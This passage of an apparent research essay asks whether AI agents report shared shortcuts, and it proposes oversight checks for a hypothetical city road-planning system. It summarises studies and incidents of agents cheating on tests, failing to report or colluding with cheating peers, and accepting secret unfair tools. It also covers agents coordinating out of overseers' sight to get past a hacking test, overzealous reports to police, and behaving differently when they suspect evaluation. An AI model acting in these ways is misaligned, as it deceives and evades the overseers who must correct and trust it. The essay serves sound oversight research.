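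Ozer and colleagues studied whether agents report another agent. They ran 420 teams of three agents, each with its own impossible task, and added a scripted teammate. With a silent teammate, 62.9% of agents cheated. The figure rose to 66.2% if the teammate admitted cheating and fell to 55.7% if it had honestly reported its faulty test. The teammate had a larger effect on models that weren't already consistently cheating or consistently honest. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, cheated 78% of the time with the silent teammate, 98% after the confession and 45% after the honest example.

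The two Claude models never cheated, and 87% to 97% of their final reports mentioned the teammate's confession. For the other five models, the figure was between 0% and 20%. None of GPT-5.6 Sol's reports mentioned the confession because its agents submitted their work as soon as the tests passed and never opened the chat.

The Claude agents reported the shortcut to the user but hardly ever raised it with the teammate. Only two replied in the chat, both urging the cheater to own up. This is partly because their instructions told them not to discuss their tasks there. But a report that only the user sees can't warn the other agents, as chat messages successfully did in Vaid's teams, so they may keep copying the shortcut until the user reads it.

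Training agents as a group may weaken reporting further. Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents that all earned the same reward, and tested it in simulated crises at several points in training. The agents kept refusing to do harm. None took control from the humans in charge, and at least 99% of those playing engineers refused to sign a doctored safety report. Reporting was less stable:

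| Simulated crisis | Reported to people, early in training | Later in training |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chance to take control from humans | 100% of runs | 7% of runs or fewer |
| Other agents planning a cyberattack | 77% of runs | 3% of runs or fewer |
| Doctored safety report | 68% of engineers | Low of 36%, then 53% at the end |

Zarov and colleagues suspect that the agents lost the habit because training didn't reward contact with outsiders, but they didn't isolate the cause. With 30 runs at each point, the drops in the first two crises are too large to be due to chance. These drops are a reason to be cautious about rewarding every mission agent for the total of all three scores.

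In a similar case outside a simulation, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unsanctioned message board in July 2026 to work out how to get past a hacking test, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). Zarov and colleagues note that no agent alerted a human.

### Whether rival missions would make agents speak up

Most of this evidence comes from situations unlike the corridor. The main experiments used coding tasks, and Vaid planted the cheat in most of his. The faulty test was easy to recognise, whereas an agent might never find out about lorries in a district without sensors. Most importantly, the agents in a team had the same mission or unrelated tasks. No published experiment seems to give agents opposed missions and a shortcut that would help all of them. The closest is probably Anthropic's test of three agents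 told to rewrite one program in different languages, but they had no common shortcut to report.

There is a good argument that rivals would flag more shortcuts, because an agent that loses when another cheats has a reason to watch it and complain. If the transport agent had won P by faking its numbers, the clean-air agent would gain 25 points by exposing it and getting Q. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes strengthening this motive with bounties for reports that an overseer has verified.

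The argument is much weaker for a shortcut like X, because X suits everyone. If somebody exposes it, the city goes back to its original four plans, and each mission's score changes as follows:

| How the city then chooses | Plan | Transport | Clean air | Ambulances |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Highest sum | P | +10 | −45 | −36 |
| Highest product of gains | Q | −20 | −20 | −36 |
| Best lowest score | R | −28 | −18 | −34 |
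| Ambulances first | S | −50 | −35 | −1 |

Only the transport agent ever gains by reporting the shortcut, and only if the city uses the sum. Under the other three rules, all three agents do better by staying silent. With the sum, the clean-air agent would need a bounty of more than 45 points to gain from reporting. Even the transport agent's report might fail, because exposing X would lead the city to choose P, the transport agent's favourite, so the others could easily dismiss a true warning as another attempt to win.

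Experiments in which agents gain by staying silent give little reason to expect them to report shortcuts. *PROVE* (2026) explains why agents that check each other's work drift into approving it unseen, as Cahyono's pairs did. The partner's work was correct in 87% of episodes, so an agent that followed the rule and rejected it was told it was wrong 87% of the time. An honest newcomer may soon start colluding too. When Cahyono kept the reward in place and replaced one member of a colluding pair with an agent running a different model, the new pair was colluding within five episodes in 69 of 90 runs.

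Competition also doesn't stop agents from making private deals. *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* (Zeng and Rudzicz, 2026) offered players in two games a secret tool to share with one partner, and told them it was unfair to the others. Ten of twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The two that refused, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, often accepted the same tool when the offer left out the word "unfair". The players could only accept or refuse, so the study didn't test whether any would have reported the offer.

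But agents don't always act to raise their scores. The Claude agents in Ozer and colleagues' teams reported a cheating teammate for no reward, and most of the other agents kept quiet even though they gained nothing from the cheating. A model's training could therefore matter more than whether its mission conflicts with another agent's. An experiment could separate the two effects by giving the same three mission agents a shortcut that raises all their scores in some runs and only one agent's score in others. If they flagged the shortcut only when it helped a rival, the city couldn't count on their rivalry to expose X.

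## Arranging checks so that a shared shortcut is reported

The mission agents may gain nothing by reporting plan X, so the city needs checks that would work even if all three kept quiet. It can build five, in roughly the order that a new plan would reach them:

1. Measure harm that falls outside every mission.
2. Test the plan with checks the agents can't see, before anything labels it accepted.
3. Give warnings a channel that reaches every agent before that label appears.
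4. Keep the power to reverse an acceptance.
5. Appoint a reviewer with no mission to serve.

### Looking where no mission looks

The city can add a column for the neighbouring district to its table of scores and mark it "not measured" until it has data. If programs may not accept a plan that affects a place marked "not measured", X goes to a person immediately.

Working out which places a plan affects is harder. Following the lorries works better than random spot checks. If the corridor borders 40 zones and the city puts temporary sensors in five of them at random, it has a one in eight chance of covering the district that gets the lorries. But if X takes 400 lorries a day off the corridor and rail freight hasn't grown, the city has 400 lorries to account for, and counts at the corridor's exits will probably show where most of them went.

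Residents' complaints and hospital records can reveal harms that nobody thought to count. But they arrive late, and complaints come mostly from people who know how to complain.

### Before and after acceptance

For coding, Vaid recommends that a system accept work only after it passes hidden tests. For a road plan, the tests could be simulated lorry counts on streets that the city picks after the agents submit the plan. The agents shouldn't learn which streets the city picked, or their next plan may avoid just those streets.

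Warnings need a waiting period as well as a channel, because they had much less effect in Vaid's teams once a cheat had been accepted into the record. For a road plan, the city could give any agent, employee or resident three working days to object, and send the reviewer a copy of each objection. The city should use the same channel to admit its own mistakes. When Vaid added a note to the record that the test was known to be faulty, copying fell from 86% to 44% with GPT-4.1, but only from 95% to 81% with GPT-5.6 Luna.

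A warning can fail even when it reaches every agent. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share files and a group chat. In mid-2025, OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. Claude Sonnet then created an empty file with the list's name, and every agent that found the file took it as proof that the list was real. Four agents spent four days searching for the list while people repeatedly told them it didn't exist. Someone needed the power to delete the file, or at least to add a label saying who had made it and on what evidence.

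The same goes for an accepted plan. The city can restore signal timings in seconds, but it can't undo people's exposure to exhaust. So X should start as a short trial with movable barriers, and the reviewer should be able to end the trial without first persuading the three agents.

### Giving the district its own agent

Once the city has measured the district, it could appoint an agent to speak for it. Suppose the district scores 0 under X and 50 under each of the other plans, with a fallback of 30 like the three missions. The new agent changes the outcome under some rules and not others:

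| Rule | Three missions | District added |
|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | X | X, with 266 to P's 245 |
| Ambulances first | X | X |
| Best lowest score | X | Q and R tie at 50 |
| Highest product of gains | X | Q |
| Hard limit of 30 for the district, then highest sum | – | P |

With the sum, X wins unless a point for the district counts more than 1.42 times as much as a point for the other missions. The hard limit and the product both rule out X immediately, because it leaves the district 30 points below its fallback.

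Adding up the scores also makes the result depend on how many agents the city appoints. If the district contained two neighbourhoods, each with its own agent and the same scores, P would have 295 points and X would still have 266, so P would win even though nothing on the streets had changed. The city would have doubled the district's weight by appointing a second agent, probably without anyone discussing whether it should. A floor for every affected area avoids this because it stays the same however many agents defend it.

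The district's agent would also be another partisan. It could exaggerate, and it would tend to object to any plan that added a lorry, even one that did far more good than harm. A more basic problem is that the city can appoint this agent only after someone has noticed that the scores leave the district out. A permanent agent for everyone the scores leave out would avoid this problem, but it would have to search widely for people who might be harmed, so it would be more like a reviewer than an advocate.

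### A reviewer with no mission

Governments already have officials of this kind. The US Inspector General Act of 1978 placed inspectors general inside federal agencies to look for waste, fraud and abuse. The head of an agency generally can't stop its inspector general's investigations, and the inspector general reports to Congress as well as to the head.

A city could copy most of this. Its reviewer would read the agents' logs, the raw sensor data and residents' complaints, and report to the council instead of the transport department. It could pause a plan but not choose one. The operator shouldn't reward the reviewer for how many plans it approves or stops, since rewarding it for stopping plans would encourage false alarms.

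Such independence can be fragile. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. An AI reviewer is even easier to neutralise, because someone can do it by editing the reviewer's instructions. Any change to those instructions should require the council's approval and leave a public record.

Reid and colleagues approach the problem from inside the group. They use "false consensus" for agents that come to agree on a shared mistake, and recommend several controls:

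- different models and prompts
- a "devil's advocate" agent that dissents
- a prompt asking each agent to reconsider its position
- a shorter, condensed history of the discussion, so that a repeated majority view carries less weight
- first answers given without sight of the others', with the order of speaking varied

These controls take little effort, and they would help if the ambulance agent had doubts about X and dropped them once the others agreed. They help much less with a gap in the data, because agents that vote blind can still all overlook the lorries. A devil's advocate objects to everything, so the others learn little from it unless it can go and look for evidence. Most of the Australian controls change how agents discuss the information they already have, but an inspector general can bring in outside evidence and report to someone other than the agents.

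Laws on protected disclosure address another obstacle, the harm that people can suffer for speaking up. The US Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers federal employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation, even if they are mistaken. An AI agent has no job to lose, but training can have a similar effect to retaliation. If an agent's reports lower its reward, or cause the next task to go to an agent that reports less, the operator will end up with agents that don't report. Reid and colleagues advise keeping safety monitors' scores out of any reward used to train the agents, so that the agents don't learn to evade the monitors. An operator could likewise leave reports out of the measures it uses to train or select agents.

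### Reviewers that make different mistakes

One reviewer will miss some shortcuts, so an operator may want several. Suppose each of three reviewers misses 20% of shortcuts. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of shortcuts get past all three. If they make identical errors, 20% do, because the second and third reviewers catch nothing the first one missed.

Real models fall in between. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 set-ups of language models to judge product data for online shops, found a correlation of 0.34 between the errors of models from different families and 0.53 within a family. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the figure for GPT, Claude and Grok was 0.56. A standard statistical model, the beta-binomial, turns these into joint misses by assuming that some cases are harder than others for every reviewer:

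| Correlation between errors | Shortcuts that all three miss |
|---:|---:|
| 0 (independent) | 0.8% |
| 0.34 | 5.7% |
| 0.53 | 9.4% |
| 0.56 | 10.0% |
| 1 (identical) | 20% |

Nobody measured these correlations on harmful shortcuts, so the percentages are only a rough guide. Still, three reviewers from different companies might well miss about ten times as many shortcuts as they would if their errors were independent.

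Adding more models soon adds little information. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The nine models together carried as much information as 2.18 independent judges, and five of them carried as much as 1.96. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, whereas we would expect fewer than one such question if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. These models, which include GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are no longer current, but the newer models that Hossain and colleagues studied shared even more of their errors.

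A reviewer of a different kind seems to help. Kohli's equivalent figure for human annotators ranged from 4.0 to 5.8 across datasets. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the errors of a leading model and a small open one had a correlation of just 0.07. The small models were right only about two thirds of the time, though, so one of them could suggest where to look but shouldn't have a veto.

Using a different model as the reviewer isn't enough if that model reviews poorly. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026) tested models reviewing each other's programs. Review by Claude Opus 4.7 raised the pass rate of GPT-5.5's drafts by 18.1 percentage points, compared with 12.9 when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own. But GPT-5.5's reviews made Claude's drafts significantly worse. An operator therefore has to test the specific pair of models it plans to use, with each in its planned role.

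### What false alarms cost

Harmful shortcuts are presumably rare, so most of the flags from even a good reviewer will be false alarms. Suppose the agents take 10,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A reviewer that catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 2% of the rest will raise about 209 flags, of which 9 are real. Someone reading them will see about 22 false alarms for each real one, and may stop reading carefully well before the end.

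More reviewers can make this better or worse, depending on how the operator combines them:

| Arrangement | Harmful actions caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer | 9 | 200 | 4% |
| Three independent reviewers, any of which can flag | 10 | 588 | 2% |
| A second reviewer rereads each flag | 8 | 20 | 29% |
| One reviewer with a false-alarm rate of 0.2% | 9 | 20 | 31% |

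The third row assumes that the second reviewer keeps 90% of the real flags and 10% of the false ones. It would discard fewer false alarms if it tended to make the same mistakes as the first. For ordinary actions, rereading the first reviewer's flags is probably the best use of a second model. But the city may prefer to let any reviewer stop the few actions that could kill someone, such as closing a road to ambulances, and accept the extra false alarms.

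A catch rate of 90% may also be optimistic. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on real software bugs. Human reviewers had caught half of these bugs before the code was merged, and the other half were found later. Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% of the bugs overall, but only 64.2% of those the human reviewers had missed. A shortcut that has already fooled three agents is more like the bugs those reviewers missed.

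Anthropic ran this kind of search after its models broke into outside companies' systems during security tests that were connected to the internet by mistake. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how the company searched about 481 million transcripts for more cases. A first scan picked out 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude reviewed those, since there were too many for any team of people to read. The search found the four incidents that Anthropic already had on file and nothing else as serious. An earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

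Operators can reduce false alarms by studying them. The UK's AI Security Institute revised a monitor for cheating several times to cut its false alarms, then ran it on cheats people had already identified to estimate how many it missed. The institute treats the resulting counts as lower bounds. A city could do the same with old road plans.

But it should be careful about which flags it dismisses. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) skimmed the cases that a grader had marked as cheating by Claude Fable 5.2, and the model's explanations made the grader look faulty. peralice then looked more closely and found that the grader was right and the model had misstated the numbers in its own code. Whoever checks a flag should therefore look at the sensor data or the code before reading the agent's explanation.

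### When models report wrongdoing, and when they get it wrong

Models sometimes report wrongdoing without being rewarded for it, as Claude Opus 5.5 did in Vaid's experiments. Vaid also cites a 2026 case study by Paglieri and colleagues in which agents on AI research teams reported a cheat to the group but had no tools to stop it from spreading. A reporting channel without the power to pause or reverse anything could easily produce the same result.

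Agents can also go too far when they report wrongdoing. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, describes tests in which the model had evidence of serious wrongdoing by its users, tools to act with, and instructions to take initiative. It often took bold action, such as locking users out of systems or emailing the media and the police. Anthropic warned that this could misfire if the model had incomplete or misleading information.

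In *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Backlund and Petersson, an agent running a simulated vending machine business wrongly concluded that the business had failed and that it had shut the business down. When the simulation kept charging the usual $2 daily fee, the agent tried to report the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Its reasoning from the false premise was fairly orderly, so a reader who saw only the report might have believed it.

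There is little evidence on how often models make mistaken reports in ordinary work, so a city should plan for both mistaken reports and missed ones. A report should name the plan, the people harmed and a piece of evidence that someone else can check. It should lead to a short pause, which does limited damage if the agent is wrong, and it should go to the city's reviewer instead of the press or the police. Reporting to the city's reviewer is weak in a case like Robodebt, where the departments running the scheme were the problem. A copy of each report should therefore go to someone outside the operator's chain of command, such as an ombudsman or the city's auditor.

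### Planting test shortcuts

The city won't find out whether any of this works by waiting for a real shortcut. It can plant harmless ones. In a simulator, for example, it could offer the agents a routing change that raises all three scores and sends traffic through a district with no sensors, and leave a delivery schedule in the shared files from which an attentive agent could work out what happens there. For each planted case, the city should record:

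- which agents, reviewers and officials flagged it, and to whom
- how long they took, and whether the flag came before acceptance
- whether other agents adopted the shortcut in the meantime
- what the reviewer did about it

The test also needs a harmless version of each case, with the same scores but with the freight moved to rail. An agent that flags both versions hasn't told them apart. The agents should take the test as a group and see one another's graded work, since Vaid's agents behaved very differently in teams. Reid and colleagues suggest testing the human reviewers too, by slipping known errors into their queue and comparing what they catch at their normal workload with what people catch when they have plenty of time.

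A small number of tests gives only weak evidence. If the agents flag all 20 planted shortcuts, the city can be 95% confident only that they would flag more than about 86% of similar ones.

The larger difficulty is that models may recognise a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In one of the institute's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of episodes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). Models sometimes also act on that possibility. When peralice added one line to a task saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice calls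 the work very tentative, and it covers a single task.

Anthropic's own audits provide similar evidence. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) notes that a judge model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three other recent Claude models. Anthropic didn't report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

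More realistic tests help. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, 2026) describes simulated tasks that none of the tested models could reliably tell from real use. That was in April, and newer models may be better at telling the difference. A city has an advantage because it can build its tests from its own old plans, maps and messages.

A model can also behave worse because it suspects it is being tested. During a UK AISI security evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. In reruns, it frequently attacked even where it said, when asked directly, that doing so would harm real people. The paper advises evaluators to count bad behaviour as important evidence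 even when the model suspects a simulation.

So the city learns more from a failed test than from a passed one. An agent that uses a planted shortcut has a problem whatever it thought was going on, but an agent that reports one may have done so only because it recognized the test. To find out whether agents report real shortcuts as often as planted ones, the city can audit a random sample of real accepted plans and compare the two rates. If the agents flagged 90% of the planted shortcuts but only 30% of the real ones that the auditors found, the city should use 30% as its estimate of how often they report shortcuts in real plans.
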